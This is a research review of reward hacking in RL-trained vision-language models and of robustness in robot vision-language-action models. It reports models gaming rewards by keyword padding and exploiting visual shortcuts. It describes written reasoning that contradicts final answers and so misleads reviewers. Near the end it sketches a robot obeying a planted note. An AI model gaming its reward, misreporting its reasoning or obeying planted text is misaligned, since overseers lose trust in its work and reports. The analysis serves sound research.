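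The training algorithm also affected how often models hacked the reward. In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence and mostly −1 for everything else. Hacking rates were 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other attempts but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one attempt in eight finds the sentence, RLOO gives it a value of 6 and GRPO gives it about 2.6, which fits the paper's suggestion that GRPO dilutes extreme rewards. A third algorithm, DAPO, had about the same hacking rate as RLOO at 2B parameters but a slightly lower rate than GRPO at 8B.

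### Why the keyword check backfired

At every model size, hacking was more common with the evidence-aware reward than with the answer-aware reward, even though the evidence-aware reward should have made the models look more carefully. It relied on a list of about 19 visible things that another model had written for each training image. A response earned points for mentioning things on the list and lost points according to the share of its main words that appeared in neither the list nor the reference answer.

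Suppose a response has 20 main words, of which 10 are on neither list and two name things in the image. If the model adds ten more items from the image list, it gains about 0.35 for mentioning them and another 0.27 because the share of unlisted words falls from a half to a third. After the deduction for length, the padding raises the score by about 0.5 points without improving the answer. An accurate description loses points if it uses words that aren't on the list.

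For the chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the word lists with Qwen3-VL-235B, a vision-language model that judged whether the response's claims were grounded in the image. They told it to treat a refusal that merely lists objects as not grounded. With this check, the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, since the keyword check ran on safety questions and the VLM check on charts. The differences are also small. With 320 questions, a rise from 25.5% to 27.7% could easily be chance, though the fact that the rate rose at all four sizes is more convincing. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) offers some independent support. It reports that visual grounding deteriorated rapidly during training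 without its verifiers, but a reward for the outcome alone still gave the best result on one benchmark.

The visual check can also serve as a gate instead of a source of points. Wang and colleagues describe a method called PEARL, which makes no update from an attempt if the model failed a check of what it perceived, so extra keywords can't compensate for misreading the image.

### The judge is a relative of the models it judges

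The judge, which Yao and colleagues call an "oracle", is Qwen3-VL-235B, a larger model from the same family as the ones they trained. Another Qwen model assigned the risk labels and wrote the reference answers, so the policy and its judge may share blind spots. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and that they used it in place of large-scale human annotation.

The problem is worst in the chart experiment, where the same VLM helped supply the reward and then measured the hacking. A policy that had learned to score well with this particular judge would appear to hack less. In the safety experiments, the judge did not contribute to the reward.

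The hacking rate also covers more than ignoring the image. The judge's instructions mostly describe needless refusals, generic replies and excessive caution, all of which can occur in a text-only model. The 48.1% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model ignored the image in nearly half of its responses.

### Shuffling the frames of a video

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) measures visual shortcuts more directly. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO to answer questions about videos, then tested it on 640 multiple-choice questions about the order of events. The model answered each question twice, once with the original video and once with the frames in random order. The shortcut score is the share of answers that stayed the same. With five options, a model that guessed at random on the shuffled video would score about 0.2.

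The score was 0.75 to 0.78 early in training, then rose to about 0.91, mostly between steps 16 and 24. A second run with a different random seed gave almost the same curve. Xu describes the early model as genuinely sensitive to the video, but that seems overstated because shuffling left at least three quarters of its answers unchanged. The score also can't show whether a model ignores the video altogether, because a single frame is sometimes enough to answer a question.

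Xu then added a penalty for correct answers that stayed the same after shuffling. The last column below is the difference between the previous two columns.

| Penalty strength | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Correct answers | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

At a penalty strength of 1, the shortcut score rose to 0.89 and later fell to 0.67, so the shortcut can be at least partly reversed. At a strength of 2, the penalty suppressed the shortcut sooner, but the score fluctuated more.

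Xu interprets the lost accuracy as the part that the shortcut had inflated, but the reward may also have caused some of the loss by favouring wrong answers over certain correct ones. In the right format, a correct answer normally earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.1. At penalty strength 1, a correct answer earns 0 if the model still gets it right after the frames are shuffled. The penalty therefore discourages correct answers to questions that can be answered from a single frame. Correct answers that depend on frame order did become more common (last column), rising by 13 points at strength 2, but total accuracy fell by 27 points.

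The penalty and the shortcut score also use the same kind of shuffling, so a model could do well on both by detecting a shuffled video and changing its answer, without understanding the original any better. A test with a different disturbance, such as playing the video backwards, would help rule this out.

Xu took checkpoints of the unpenalised model from before, during and after the rise in the score, and trained each for 50 more steps with the penalty at strength 1. The early checkpoint's score fell to 0.60, while the late one's stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88. He concludes there is a critical window for intervening. But the model trained with the penalty from the start ran for 150 steps, and its score also fell late, so the late checkpoint may have needed more training. All of these results come from one model.

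### Captions that contradict the picture

Relying on the text instead of the image becomes dangerous when the text is wrong. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed false captions before simple visual questions. For example, a question about how many chairs are in an image might begin "This is an image with five chairs" when there are three. The researchers tested five open models that other groups had made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using reinforcement learning.

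The false captions substantially reduced accuracy. A caption that only said "This is an image" made little difference, and a correct caption raised accuracy, so the models were responding to what the captions said and not just to a longer prompt. A warning that the caption might be wrong raised accuracy when the caption was false but lowered it when the caption was true. The models apparently weighted the caption according to the prompt's wording, without checking it against the image.

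Zhao and colleagues also asked the models to draw a box around an object that a sentence described, after a caption that put the object on the wrong side of the image. They measured how far each box overlapped with the correct one. The loss of overlap varied enormously:

| Model | Training | Relative loss of overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Starting model | 6% |
| VLAA-Thinker | With reinforcement learning | 6% |
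| Vision-R1 | With reinforcement learning | 13% |
| SpaceR | With reinforcement learning | 39% |
| Video-R1 | With reinforcement learning | 52% |

Reinforcement learning can evidently leave a model much easier to mislead, but it doesn't have to. The groups used different data and rewards, and most of them also used supervised fine-tuning, so the table can't show which of these made some models easier to mislead. Four closed models from OpenAI and Google lost less accuracy on the visual questions than the open ones, though they also made mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly counted one cat and its reflection despite a caption claiming two cats, but accepted a caption claiming that a picture of four bananas had none.

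Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy with false captions rose during their own GRPO runs, along with accuracy on normal questions, but the model's written reasoning became less consistent with its final answer. In one example, a model reasoned that a room had one curtain and then chose "2", which was correct. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format, so it did not penalize reasoning that contradicted the answer. Someone who read the reasoning to check whether the model had used the image would be misled.

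They then added captions and openings for the reasoning, some true and some false, to 40% of the training questions about counting and spatial relations. Accuracy with false captions recovered almost to its normal level, but the reasoning still drifted. Next they gave credit only if the answer was correct and the reasoning agreed with it. This kept the two consistent, but combining it with the added captions made training collapse onto a new shortcut. When a caption is true, a model can earn full reward by repeating it in both the reasoning and the answer, without learning to tell true captions from false ones. Results also varied between random seeds, sometimes by more than the effect of changing the training data.

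### Making the image necessary

The safety, video and caption studies measure different things, and none of them shows that a trained model stops using images altogether. They all show that training on a narrow reward can damage what the reward leaves out: the quality of a reply, sensitivity to the order of events, or the link between reasoning and answer. They also show that adding another term to the reward is risky. Keyword checks encouraged padding, and the reward for consistent reasoning encouraged copying captions. Xu's penalty lowered the shortcut score but also greatly reduced accuracy.

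Ye and colleagues kept the reward and changed the questions. They drew plots of labelled points and asked questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The lowest point is at (−1, −1) in one plot and at (6, −1) in another, so a model can't answer from the text alone. They trained a 7B model on plots with 8 or 12 points, and its accuracy on plots with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. After 30 steps, training on grey canvases had produced almost none of the improvement that training on real plots had.

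Much of the shortcut returned when Ye and colleagues put a caption containing the answer beside each training image. The model earned almost the same reward as one trained without captions, but after 30 steps its accuracy on plots without captions had risen by only 12 points, compared with 32 for the other model.

Training only on plots lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture that was one-third plots avoided this loss and kept over 80% of the improvement on 20-point plots. The method is easy to apply to plots because the program that draws them can also supply every answer. Ye and colleagues have not yet tried it on photographs, where developers would first have to measure how much of each answer can be inferred from the question's wording.

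## How does distribution shift change when a policy starts from a foundation model?

A policy can rely on a shortcut that goes unnoticed until conditions change. For example, a robot that has learned where a bowl usually stands, instead of how to find it, works well until someone moves the bowl. Starting from a foundation model could help, because its training data include far more variety in rooms, lighting and phrasing than the data used to train an agent from scratch. Tests of robot models give some support for this, mainly for changes in how a scene looks. The same models often fail when an object, a camera or the robot's arm starts in a new position.

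### Five things that can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify shifts by which part of the reinforcement learning loop has changed. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

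Here s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. The vertical bar means "given", so p(o | s) is the probability of each observation given the state. A distribution shift is a change in the mechanism behind at least one factor. The factor p(s) is a separate source of shift only at the start of an episode, because later states follow from earlier ones.

Wibowo and colleagues made each change separately in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one goal, where the agent sees only the cells around it. They trained the standard algorithms DQN, A2C and PPO for 250 episodes before each change and 150 after it.

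| What changes | Example in the grid | DQN's average loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The agent starts on the right side instead of at the bottom | 44 points |
| Observation | The agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions | 55 points |
| Policy implementation | The computer rounds the numbers that determine the policy's choice of action | 13 points |
| Dynamics | The obstacles move one cell per step instead of standing still | 19 points |
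| Reward | The goal earns 1 instead of 10, an obstacle costs 1 instead of 10, and a move costs 0.1 instead of 0.0001 | 25 points |

The last column is calculated from the published average success rates. It compares the 150 later episodes with a run in which nothing changed.

The algorithms were vulnerable to different changes. The moving obstacles harmed PPO most, while DQN recovered from them best. The shifted view sharply reduced the performance of DQN and A2C but only slightly reduced PPO's. Wibowo and colleagues therefore argue that nobody should call a method "robust to distribution shift" without naming the changes it was tested on.

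By their definition, a shift requires a change in mechanism, so an agent that reaches new states because it has learned something has not undergone one. A shift can also be invisible at first. Suppose a robot starts on the left of a room 70% of the time. Later it starts there only 30% of the time, but someone has also mirrored its camera. The camera still shows "left" in 70% of starts, so only the robot's movements, which now appear mirrored, can reveal the change.

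Developers often compress large models to fit on a robot's computer, which changes how the policy is implemented. None of the earlier robustness studies that Wibowo and colleagues mapped had tested this kind of change.

### What pretraining adds

An agent trained from scratch has one set of training conditions, which a tester can compare with the conditions of use. A vision-language-action model (VLA) involves three distributions: the web data and robot recordings used in pretraining, the narrower data used in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and the conditions in the home or factory where it works. A table-clearing robot may have been trained on thousands of photographs of glass tables without ever having moved its arm over one.

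A VLA's knowledge of images and words comes from huge datasets, but its movements come from a comparatively small amount of robot data. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch. A VLA may correctly recognise a new object and still fail to pick it up. The experiments used π0.5, a VLA that Physical Intelligence had already trained for 280,000 steps on web images and text. Morgan and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations per task.

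Language makes the range of possible inputs much larger. In the grid, an experimenter can list every cell and every move, but nobody can list everything a user might ask a robot to do. The five-part classification also has no separate category for instructions. Rewording a request changes only the observation, while asking for tomato sauce instead of soup also changes the goal and the reward. The robot should act the same way when a request is reworded and differently when the goal changes, so a single score for "language robustness" can easily mislead.

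Failures also become harder to foresee. The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun knew that it had always been at the end of the level during training. Morgan and colleagues could give neither the exact size nor the contents of the dataset behind π0.5. A tester who builds a new scene therefore can't tell whether the model has seen something similar, so a success may reflect memory. A failure may come from a gap in the training data that nobody thought to look for.

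### Three harder versions of one robot test

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out 40 household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Robotics researchers use it more than any other test of VLAs. Scores are close to 100%, with six recent models averaging between 96.5% and 98.1% in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026). However, the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from barely visible differences in where the objects start.

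*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, an openly available model, along with π0 and π0.5, after changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Each model had 50 attempts per task. The models succeeded in over 90% of attempts at the standard tasks, but their success rates fell sharply when objects were moved or the task changed slightly. On one group of ten tasks, moving the objects reduced the success rate to 0% for OpenVLA and π0 and to 38% for π0.5. OpenVLA and π0 always failed once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π0.5 always failed after about 0.4 units.

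The robots' movements suggest why. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot still reached for its usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of soup there, it picked up the soup. A model could put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove as separate tasks, but it failed when one instruction combined them.

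Zhou and colleagues conclude that the high standard scores mostly reflect memorised movements. That seems right for OpenVLA and π0 when objects move, but the conclusion is too strong as a claim about all three models, because a policy that only replayed movements would not have scored 38%.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. The averages in the table are calculated from the ten models' individual scores.

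| What changed | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91% | 97% | 94% | 86% |
| Camera view | 28% | 60% | 16% | 66% |
| Robot's starting pose | 31% | 37% | 7% | 25% |
| Sensor noise | 51% | 77% | 79% | 76% |
| Object layout | 61% | 77% | 70% | 70% |
| Lighting | 61% | 86% | 80% | 73% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65% | 82% | 61% | 63% |
| Background | 68% | 92% | 79% | 68% |

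Changes to the camera view and the robot's starting pose reduced performance by far the most. The figure for object layout combines two changes that had different effects. Adding objects to the table made little difference to several models, while moving the target object caused large drops, consistent with the results of Zhou and colleagues.

A second camera on the robot's wrist also helped. When the outside camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60% of attempts with the wrist camera, while a version without it succeeded in 17%. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its close-up view of the object stays much the same.

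Most developers train VLAs by imitation, so these results mainly apply to policies before reinforcement learning. One of the ten models, RIPT-VLA, had been trained further with reinforcement learning. It scored 58% with a changed camera view and 37% with a changed starting pose, almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT.

Newer models do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the ABot-M0 model succeeded in 80% of the 10,030 altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus without training on any of them. The order of difficulty was similar, though. The model succeeded in 61% of tasks with a changed starting pose and 66% with a changed camera view, compared with 94% or more for changes in lighting and background.

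Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested models against 22 disturbances that might arise in everyday use. These affect the camera images, the instruction, the robot's sense of its own position, the commands sent to its motors, or the objects around it. They applied each disturbance at three strengths, for a total of 13,200 disturbed attempts per model.

| Model | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
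|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% |

Scores without disturbances were a poor predictor of scores with them. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA tied at 95% when undisturbed, but GR00T-N1.7 scored almost 8 points higher under disturbance. Covering part of the camera image was the most harmful disturbance on average, reducing the models' success rate to a third of normal.

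Some of the losses are hard to interpret because they don't grow with the severity of the fault. With motion blur, TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its normal success at all three strengths, while π0.5 declined as expected, keeping 67% at the mildest strength, 36% at the middle one and 0.5% at the strongest. Four models also did about as well with no position readings as with one reading in ten missing. If a slight fault lowers success as much as a severe one, part of the loss may come from the test procedure rather than the fault. The averages in the table could therefore overstate the effect of a mild disturbance.

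### Why the weakest point differs between tests

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 disturbances on LIBERO tasks and found that the robot was most vulnerable to disturbances in its actions. Random errors in the motor commands equal to 2.5% of the maximum allowed value cut π0's success rate from 96% to 52%, and errors of 5% reduced it to zero. Across the full set of tests, π0's success rate averaged 44% with disturbed actions, 63% with disturbed images, 75% with a disturbed environment and 81% with altered instructions.

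Their explanation is that a policy trained on a fixed set of demonstrations has not learned to recover from its own errors. A wrong movement puts the arm somewhere no demonstration covers, where the next movement is more likely to be wrong too. In theory, the total error can grow with the square of the task's length, so making a task twice as long could quadruple the error. If the policy can practise and correct itself, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, the error grows only in proportion to the length.

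Results for an agent trained by reinforcement learning fit this explanation but don't prove it. In a benchmark result that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed, a PPO agent controlling a simulated running robot lost 34% of its return when noise disturbed its actions and 84% when noise disturbed its observations. The noise had the same standard deviation in both cases, but that doesn't make the two disturbances equally severe.

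Much of the disagreement between the VLA tests arises because they vary different conditions. Zhou and colleagues did not move the camera, Fei and colleagues did not disturb the motor commands, and LIBERO-MOR does not vary the robot's starting pose.

Studies can also use similar labels for quite different changes. π0 succeeded in only 16% of attempts when Fei and colleagues moved the camera, but in 73% to 75% when Guo and colleagues rotated or shifted the image. A shifted image still shows the scene from the same angle, whereas moving the camera changes how every distance appears, so the policy has to work out the new relation between what it sees and where its arm should go.

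The strength of a disturbance has no common unit either. π0 succeeded 94% of the time with the motion blur that Guo and colleagues used, whereas π0.5 almost never succeeded under the strongest blur in LIBERO-MOR. Guo and colleagues tried to solve this by expressing noise as a share of the maximum value in each channel. But a 5% error in a motor command and a 5% error in a pixel's brightness are not equally likely or equally serious in a real home.

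Effects also vary within groups of disturbances. In the 17-disturbance study, dead pixels in the image were the worst single disturbance for π0, at 21%, although image disturbances were not the most harmful group on average. In LIBERO-MOR's action group, the models kept 48% of their normal success when commands were delayed and 70% when commands were dropped.

These tests therefore can't show that any one channel is the weakest for VLAs in general. They all show that changes in spatial arrangement can cause severe failures, in two cases even in models with nearly perfect standard scores. A buyer would also need to know how often each disturbance occurs where the robot will be used. For example, delayed commands are a concern in a warehouse with a slow network, as are changes in camera view in a home where children bump into the robot's camera.

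### Does broad pretraining help?

*Colosseum V2* comes closest to answering this question because it compares a policy that starts from a foundation model, π0.5, with one that does not, ACT. Morgan and colleagues trained π0.5 and ACT, which is much smaller and has no pretraining, on the same demonstrations of 28 simulated tasks, 16 with one arm and 12 with two. They tested both policies under 19 changes, with 200 attempts for each task and change.

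| | ACT, one arm | π0.5, one arm | ACT, two arms | π0.5, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with no change | 29% | 21% | 45% | 13% |
| Average loss under visual changes | 29 points | 8 points | 29 points | 10 points |

The losses are calculated only from tasks with at least 10% success before the change, so they can't be subtracted from the row above. π0.5 lost far less than ACT when colours, textures, lighting or the camera changed. Morgan and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining and to its much larger image network, which has about 400 million parameters to ACT's 11 million, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. π0.5 was also worse at the unchanged tasks, so its success rate had less room to fall.

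The advantage did not carry over reliably to changes in position. When objects started in random poses, π0.5 lost less performance than ACT on the one-armed tasks (13% against 22%) but more on the two-armed ones (51% against 41%). Web images can teach a model to recognize a pot in different lighting, but they contain no examples of two robot arms lifting one.

Pretraining on robot data may help more with movement. *Hi3R-VLA* (2026) compares versions of one model with and without pretraining on DROID, a collection of real-robot recordings. On RoboTwin2, a simulated benchmark, pretraining raised the success rate by 17.1 points under randomised conditions, and by considerably less when the test closely resembled the training data. On other tasks, it added 18.6 points when the model had only 5 demonstrations to learn from, and 6.5 points when it had 50. This is better evidence than a comparison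 between unrelated models because most of the design stays the same.

The π models often do better in other tests too. π0.5 had the highest score under disturbance in LIBERO-MOR, and in LIBERO-PRO it had some success on the tasks where the other two models fell to zero. In Guo and colleagues' tests, π0 beat OpenVLA by 27.9 points and π0-FAST by 5.1.

It is less clear how much of this is due to pretraining. π0 and π0-FAST start from the same VLM, so Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the part of π0 that generates movements. Fei and colleagues say that diverse training made both models more robust, but their results are mixed. π0 dropped from 94% to 7% when the robot's starting pose changed, the largest loss from that change among all ten models.

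The amount of fine-tuning data also affects robustness. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned π0 to pick up a bowl with a real robot, using 25, 50 or 100 demonstrations. Under normal conditions, it succeeded every time with all three amounts. With disturbances, its success rate was 37.5% after 25 demonstrations, 60% after 50 and 65% after 100, so the gains were shrinking. Training directly for robustness can improve it more than adding demonstrations does.

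### When small losses mean that the robot isn't listening

In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average loss of the seven changes. VLAs may have inherited a good understanding of language from pretraining, or they may not use the instruction at all. The result is consistent with both explanations, because rewording keeps the goal the same, so a robot that ignores the instruction will still do the right thing.

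| Test | Robot that follows instructions | Robot that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| New words, same goal | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| No instruction | Can't know the goal | Succeeds |
| New goal, same scene | Succeeds | Does the old task |

Fei and colleagues ran the two more informative tests. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as it did with the original one on the LIBERO tasks that involve picking out an object, and got much worse only on the longest tasks. The researchers then kept the scene but changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. When Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters, the robot also made nearly the same movements as before.

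This can happen if each scene in the training data always comes with the same task. A model can then learn to do the scene's usual task rather than follow the instruction. As in CoinRun, both habits earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning on the same scenes would not correct the wrong one.

A policy can score well on language robustness because it ignores its instructions. In *Colosseum V2*, ACT's success rate barely changed when Morgan and colleagues reworded the instruction, removed it, swapped it for another task's, or replaced it with random words. They suspect that ACT ignores its language input. On two-armed tasks, π0.5 lost 64% of its successes when they reworded the instruction and 91% when they replaced it with random words. ACT therefore looks far more robust to language changes, although only π0.5 was clearly using the instructions.

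π0.5 did not use them well, however, since a new wording for the same request should have made little difference. It also lost 88% with another task's instruction, and this figure needs care. The score apparently still depended on the original task, so a robot that tried to obey the new instruction would have failed.

Some researchers now test robustness to language separately from other kinds of robustness. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* does this and leaves the wording condition out of its robustness average. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests whether a robot in a familiar scene will carry out a newly assigned task that is as plausible there as the ones it was trained on. All the models it tested did poorly and reverted to tasks from their training.

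Many models use instructions in a limited way rather than ignoring them. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) argues that an instruction calls up a familiar family of movements, which the model then adjusts using camera images. The model fails to combine words and images when the same words require a different movement in a new scene. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) likewise suggests that language may serve mainly as a label for the task. The VLAs it tested had trouble with instructions about how to act, such as a correction during a movement.

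Improving one kind of robustness can weaken another. *APT* (2026) reports that a method called LangForce did better than π0.5 when the task changed but much worse when the wording stayed the same and the objects moved. A robot that relies less on the usual arrangement of a scene may follow new instructions better, but it loses a cue that helped it act.

### When text in the room becomes an order

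The changes described so far are accidental, but an attacker can also search for the conditions that a policy handles worst, as the adversaries did against KataGo. A VLM gives attackers another method because it can understand a written sign and may treat the words as an instruction. An agent trained from scratch in a grid would process the same sign only as a pattern of pixels.

Suppose the owner asks the table-clearing robot to load the dishwasher, but a visitor has left a note with instructions to throw the plates away. The request arrives as text and the note through the camera, but the same network processes both. Developers can train the network to obey only the owner, but its design doesn't guarantee this. In Wibowo and colleagues' classification, the note is a change in the initial state, like an extra cup on the table. But the note's effect depends on what its words mean, so testing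 the robot with extra cups reveals little about how it will respond to the note. The VLMs that accepted false captions had a related weakness.

The closest measurements in these robot tests concern extra text in the instruction. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen and colleagues added one to three distracting clauses to the original request. A single added clause cut success from more than 90% of attempts to about 1 in 200 for OpenVLA-OFT and about 3 in 200 for AVA-VLA. The other five models kept roughly 60% to 73% of their normal success rate. Guo and colleagues report a milder effect for π0, whose success rate fell from 96% to 79% with ambiguous and distracting prompts.

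OpenVLA-OFT's collapse is surprising because the model could do some tasks with no instruction at all. Apparently a policy can break down when the text of an instruction looks unfamiliar, even if it makes little use of the instruction's meaning.

Neither experiment put the text in the robot's surroundings, and both measured whether the robot failed at its original task, not whether it obeyed someone else's order. A robot that defaults to its usual task when its owner asks for something new might well ignore a stranger's note too. Better instruction-following could remove that accidental protection, unless the robot also learns whose instructions to follow.

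## Can reinforcement learning make robot models more robust and safer?

Most of the robot models in those tests had learned by copying people, so they had little chance to learn to recover from mistakes. Good demonstrations are also expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning lets the model practise. It can also teach the model to avoid causing harm, but only if the designers measure the harm and include it in training.

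### How a robot model practises

Robotics researchers traditionally had to write a separate reward for each task. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded the model with 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. They started with a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained to copy demonstrations and had it attempt each task several times in a simulator. The attempts differed because the model drew its movements at random according to their probabilities, as a language model draws words. GRPO then made the movements in successful attempts more likely. Every movement in a successful attempt got the same credit, even if it was clumsy or knocked something over.

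The researchers discarded groups in which every attempt had the same result, since these give GRPO no training signal, and sampled more groups. They also made the policy choose movements more randomly and let each update raise the probability of an unlikely movement further than usual. Each of these changes added roughly 10 to 15 percentage points to the success rate on LIBERO's longest tasks. They dropped the KL penalty, partly because it might discourage new behaviour.

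Reinforcement learning raised average success on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, from 91.0% to 99.1%. When the model had first been trained on only one demonstration per task instead of 50, reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 48.9% to 96.9%, so in simulation it can replace most of the demonstrations. However, a model that never succeeded at the start learned nothing, and one that succeeded less than 5% of the time barely improved.

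*Towards Long-Lived Robots*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, describes the trade-offs in choosing where a robot model practises. A simulator can run many attempts in parallel and provides the exact position of every object, but it differs from the real world. Practising on a real robot avoids that difference, but it takes a lot of human labour and success is harder to measure. A learned world model can supply frequent rewards without moving a real robot, but its prediction errors make reward hacking more likely.

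### Does practice generalise better than copying?

A model can score highly on the standard LIBERO tasks by memorising movements, so Li and colleagues also trained on nine of the ten tasks in a group and tested on the remaining one. They repeated this with three held-out tasks in each of three groups, and compared reinforcement learning with further training to copy demonstrations.

| Type of task | After more copying | After reinforcement learning |
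|---|---|---|
| New goals | All three tasks fell to 0% | Gains of 5 to 15 points |
| New objects | One task improved by 16.8 points, two failed | All three improved, by up to 36.5 points |
| New spatial arrangements | One task fell by 10 points, two failed completely | Gains of 28.5, 7.1 and 13.3 points |

These are large differences, but the held-out tasks were apparently not entirely new. Both methods started from the model that had copied one demonstration of each task, apparently including the held-out ones. That would explain why the model could already do one of them 57.8% of the time. On that task, copying and reinforcement learning produced almost the same gain (16.8 and 16.4 points). The experiment is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning preserves and extends existing skills than that it creates new ones.

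The amount of experience also differed. Copying used 450 demonstrations, while reinforcement learning made several attempts in each of 450 starting scenes. The extra attempts are an advantage of practising in a simulator, but they make it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the learning method.

Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than copying because it updates the model on outputs it already produces, rather than on a fixed set of demonstrations. Research on language models suggests that such updates are less likely to erase old skills. They tested a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't run the robot. The model proposes several short movements for a recorded scene and earns more reward for those closer to the demonstrated movement. When a model learned LIBERO tasks one after another, this method had a 22% higher average success rate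 than copying. But because the robot never carries out the proposed movements, the model gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

Li and colleagues also tested their simulator-trained policy on real robot arms, with backgrounds it had not seen. Across four tasks with 50 trials each, the policy succeeded in 17.5% of trials after copying demonstrations and 38.5% after reinforcement learning. On the hardest task, picking up a bottle, its success rate rose from 0% to 14%. The improvement carried over to real robots, but the policy still failed in more than 60% of trials.

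In one simulated task, the demonstrations showed the robot gripping a can, lifting it and setting it down beside a pot. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can across the table instead. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut" and present it as a useful discovery. Pushing is fine if the can is closed and the designers care only about its final position. But unless the test for success included spills, the robot would get the same reward for pushing an open can and spilling it.

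### Training for robustness directly

Practice under one set of conditions may also make a policy too dependent on them. Hongyin Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this claim about ordinary reinforcement learning for VLAs. Their paper is called *RobustVLA*, like the 17-disturbance study by Guo and colleagues, but it is a separate work. They train the policy with noise in its camera images and motor commands, and add two penalties to the usual PPO training loss:

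loss = PPO loss + α · E‖∇ₛ log π(a | s)‖² + β · E‖μ_new(s) − μ_old(s)‖²

The first penalty, *Jacobian regularisation*, measures how sharply the probability of an action changes when the observation changes slightly. Suppose rotating the camera image by a few degrees cuts the probability of the robot's chosen movement from 60% to 20%. The penalty pushes training towards a policy for which the same rotation makes little difference. The researchers cap the penalty so that a few extreme cases don't dominate.

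The second penalty compares the current policy's average action, μ_new, with its average action before the latest round of updates, μ_old. This discourages sudden changes in behaviour during training. α and β set the strength of the two penalties.

Hongyin Zhang and colleagues derive the penalties from an upper bound on how much reward the policy can lose compared with an ideal one. Leaving out a constant, the bound is:

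H · L_r · L^H · (e + Σδᵢ + λε + σ√d)

H is the number of steps in the task, L is the most one step can magnify a small difference in the robot's situation, and L_r is how sharply the reward can change. Inside the brackets, e is the starting model's error, δᵢ is the change in the policy at update i, and λε is the policy's sensitivity to its observations times the size of the observation noise. The last term is the effect of motor noise of size σ on an action with d components.

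The bound supports the idea that sensitive or rapidly changing policies are risky, but it is too loose to predict a success rate. If each step magnifies differences by 5%, L^H is about 130 after 100 steps. The bound also grows with every update, so it is smallest for a policy with no reinforcement learning. Neither penalty reduces the motor-noise term, so any improvement under motor noise must come from the other terms or from training with noise.

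The researchers tested the method on disturbed versions of LIBERO.

| Model | Training | Disturbed images | Motor noise, three strengths | Rotated image and mild motor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Imitation | 80.6% | 53.5% | 69.5% |
| RIPT-VLA | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 80.8% | 50.5% | 78.2% |
| RobustVLA | With both penalties | 82.5% | 54.8% | 78.7% |
| RobustVLA-C | With penalties and noise adjusted to the policy's success | 82.2% | 54.7% | 82.1% |

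These results only partly support the claim that ordinary reinforcement learning over-adapts. Compared with OpenVLA-OFT, RIPT-VLA scored 3 points lower with motor noise alone, about the same with disturbed images, and almost 9 points higher with the combined disturbance. Scores are higher in the last column than in the one before it because the last column uses only the mildest motor noise.

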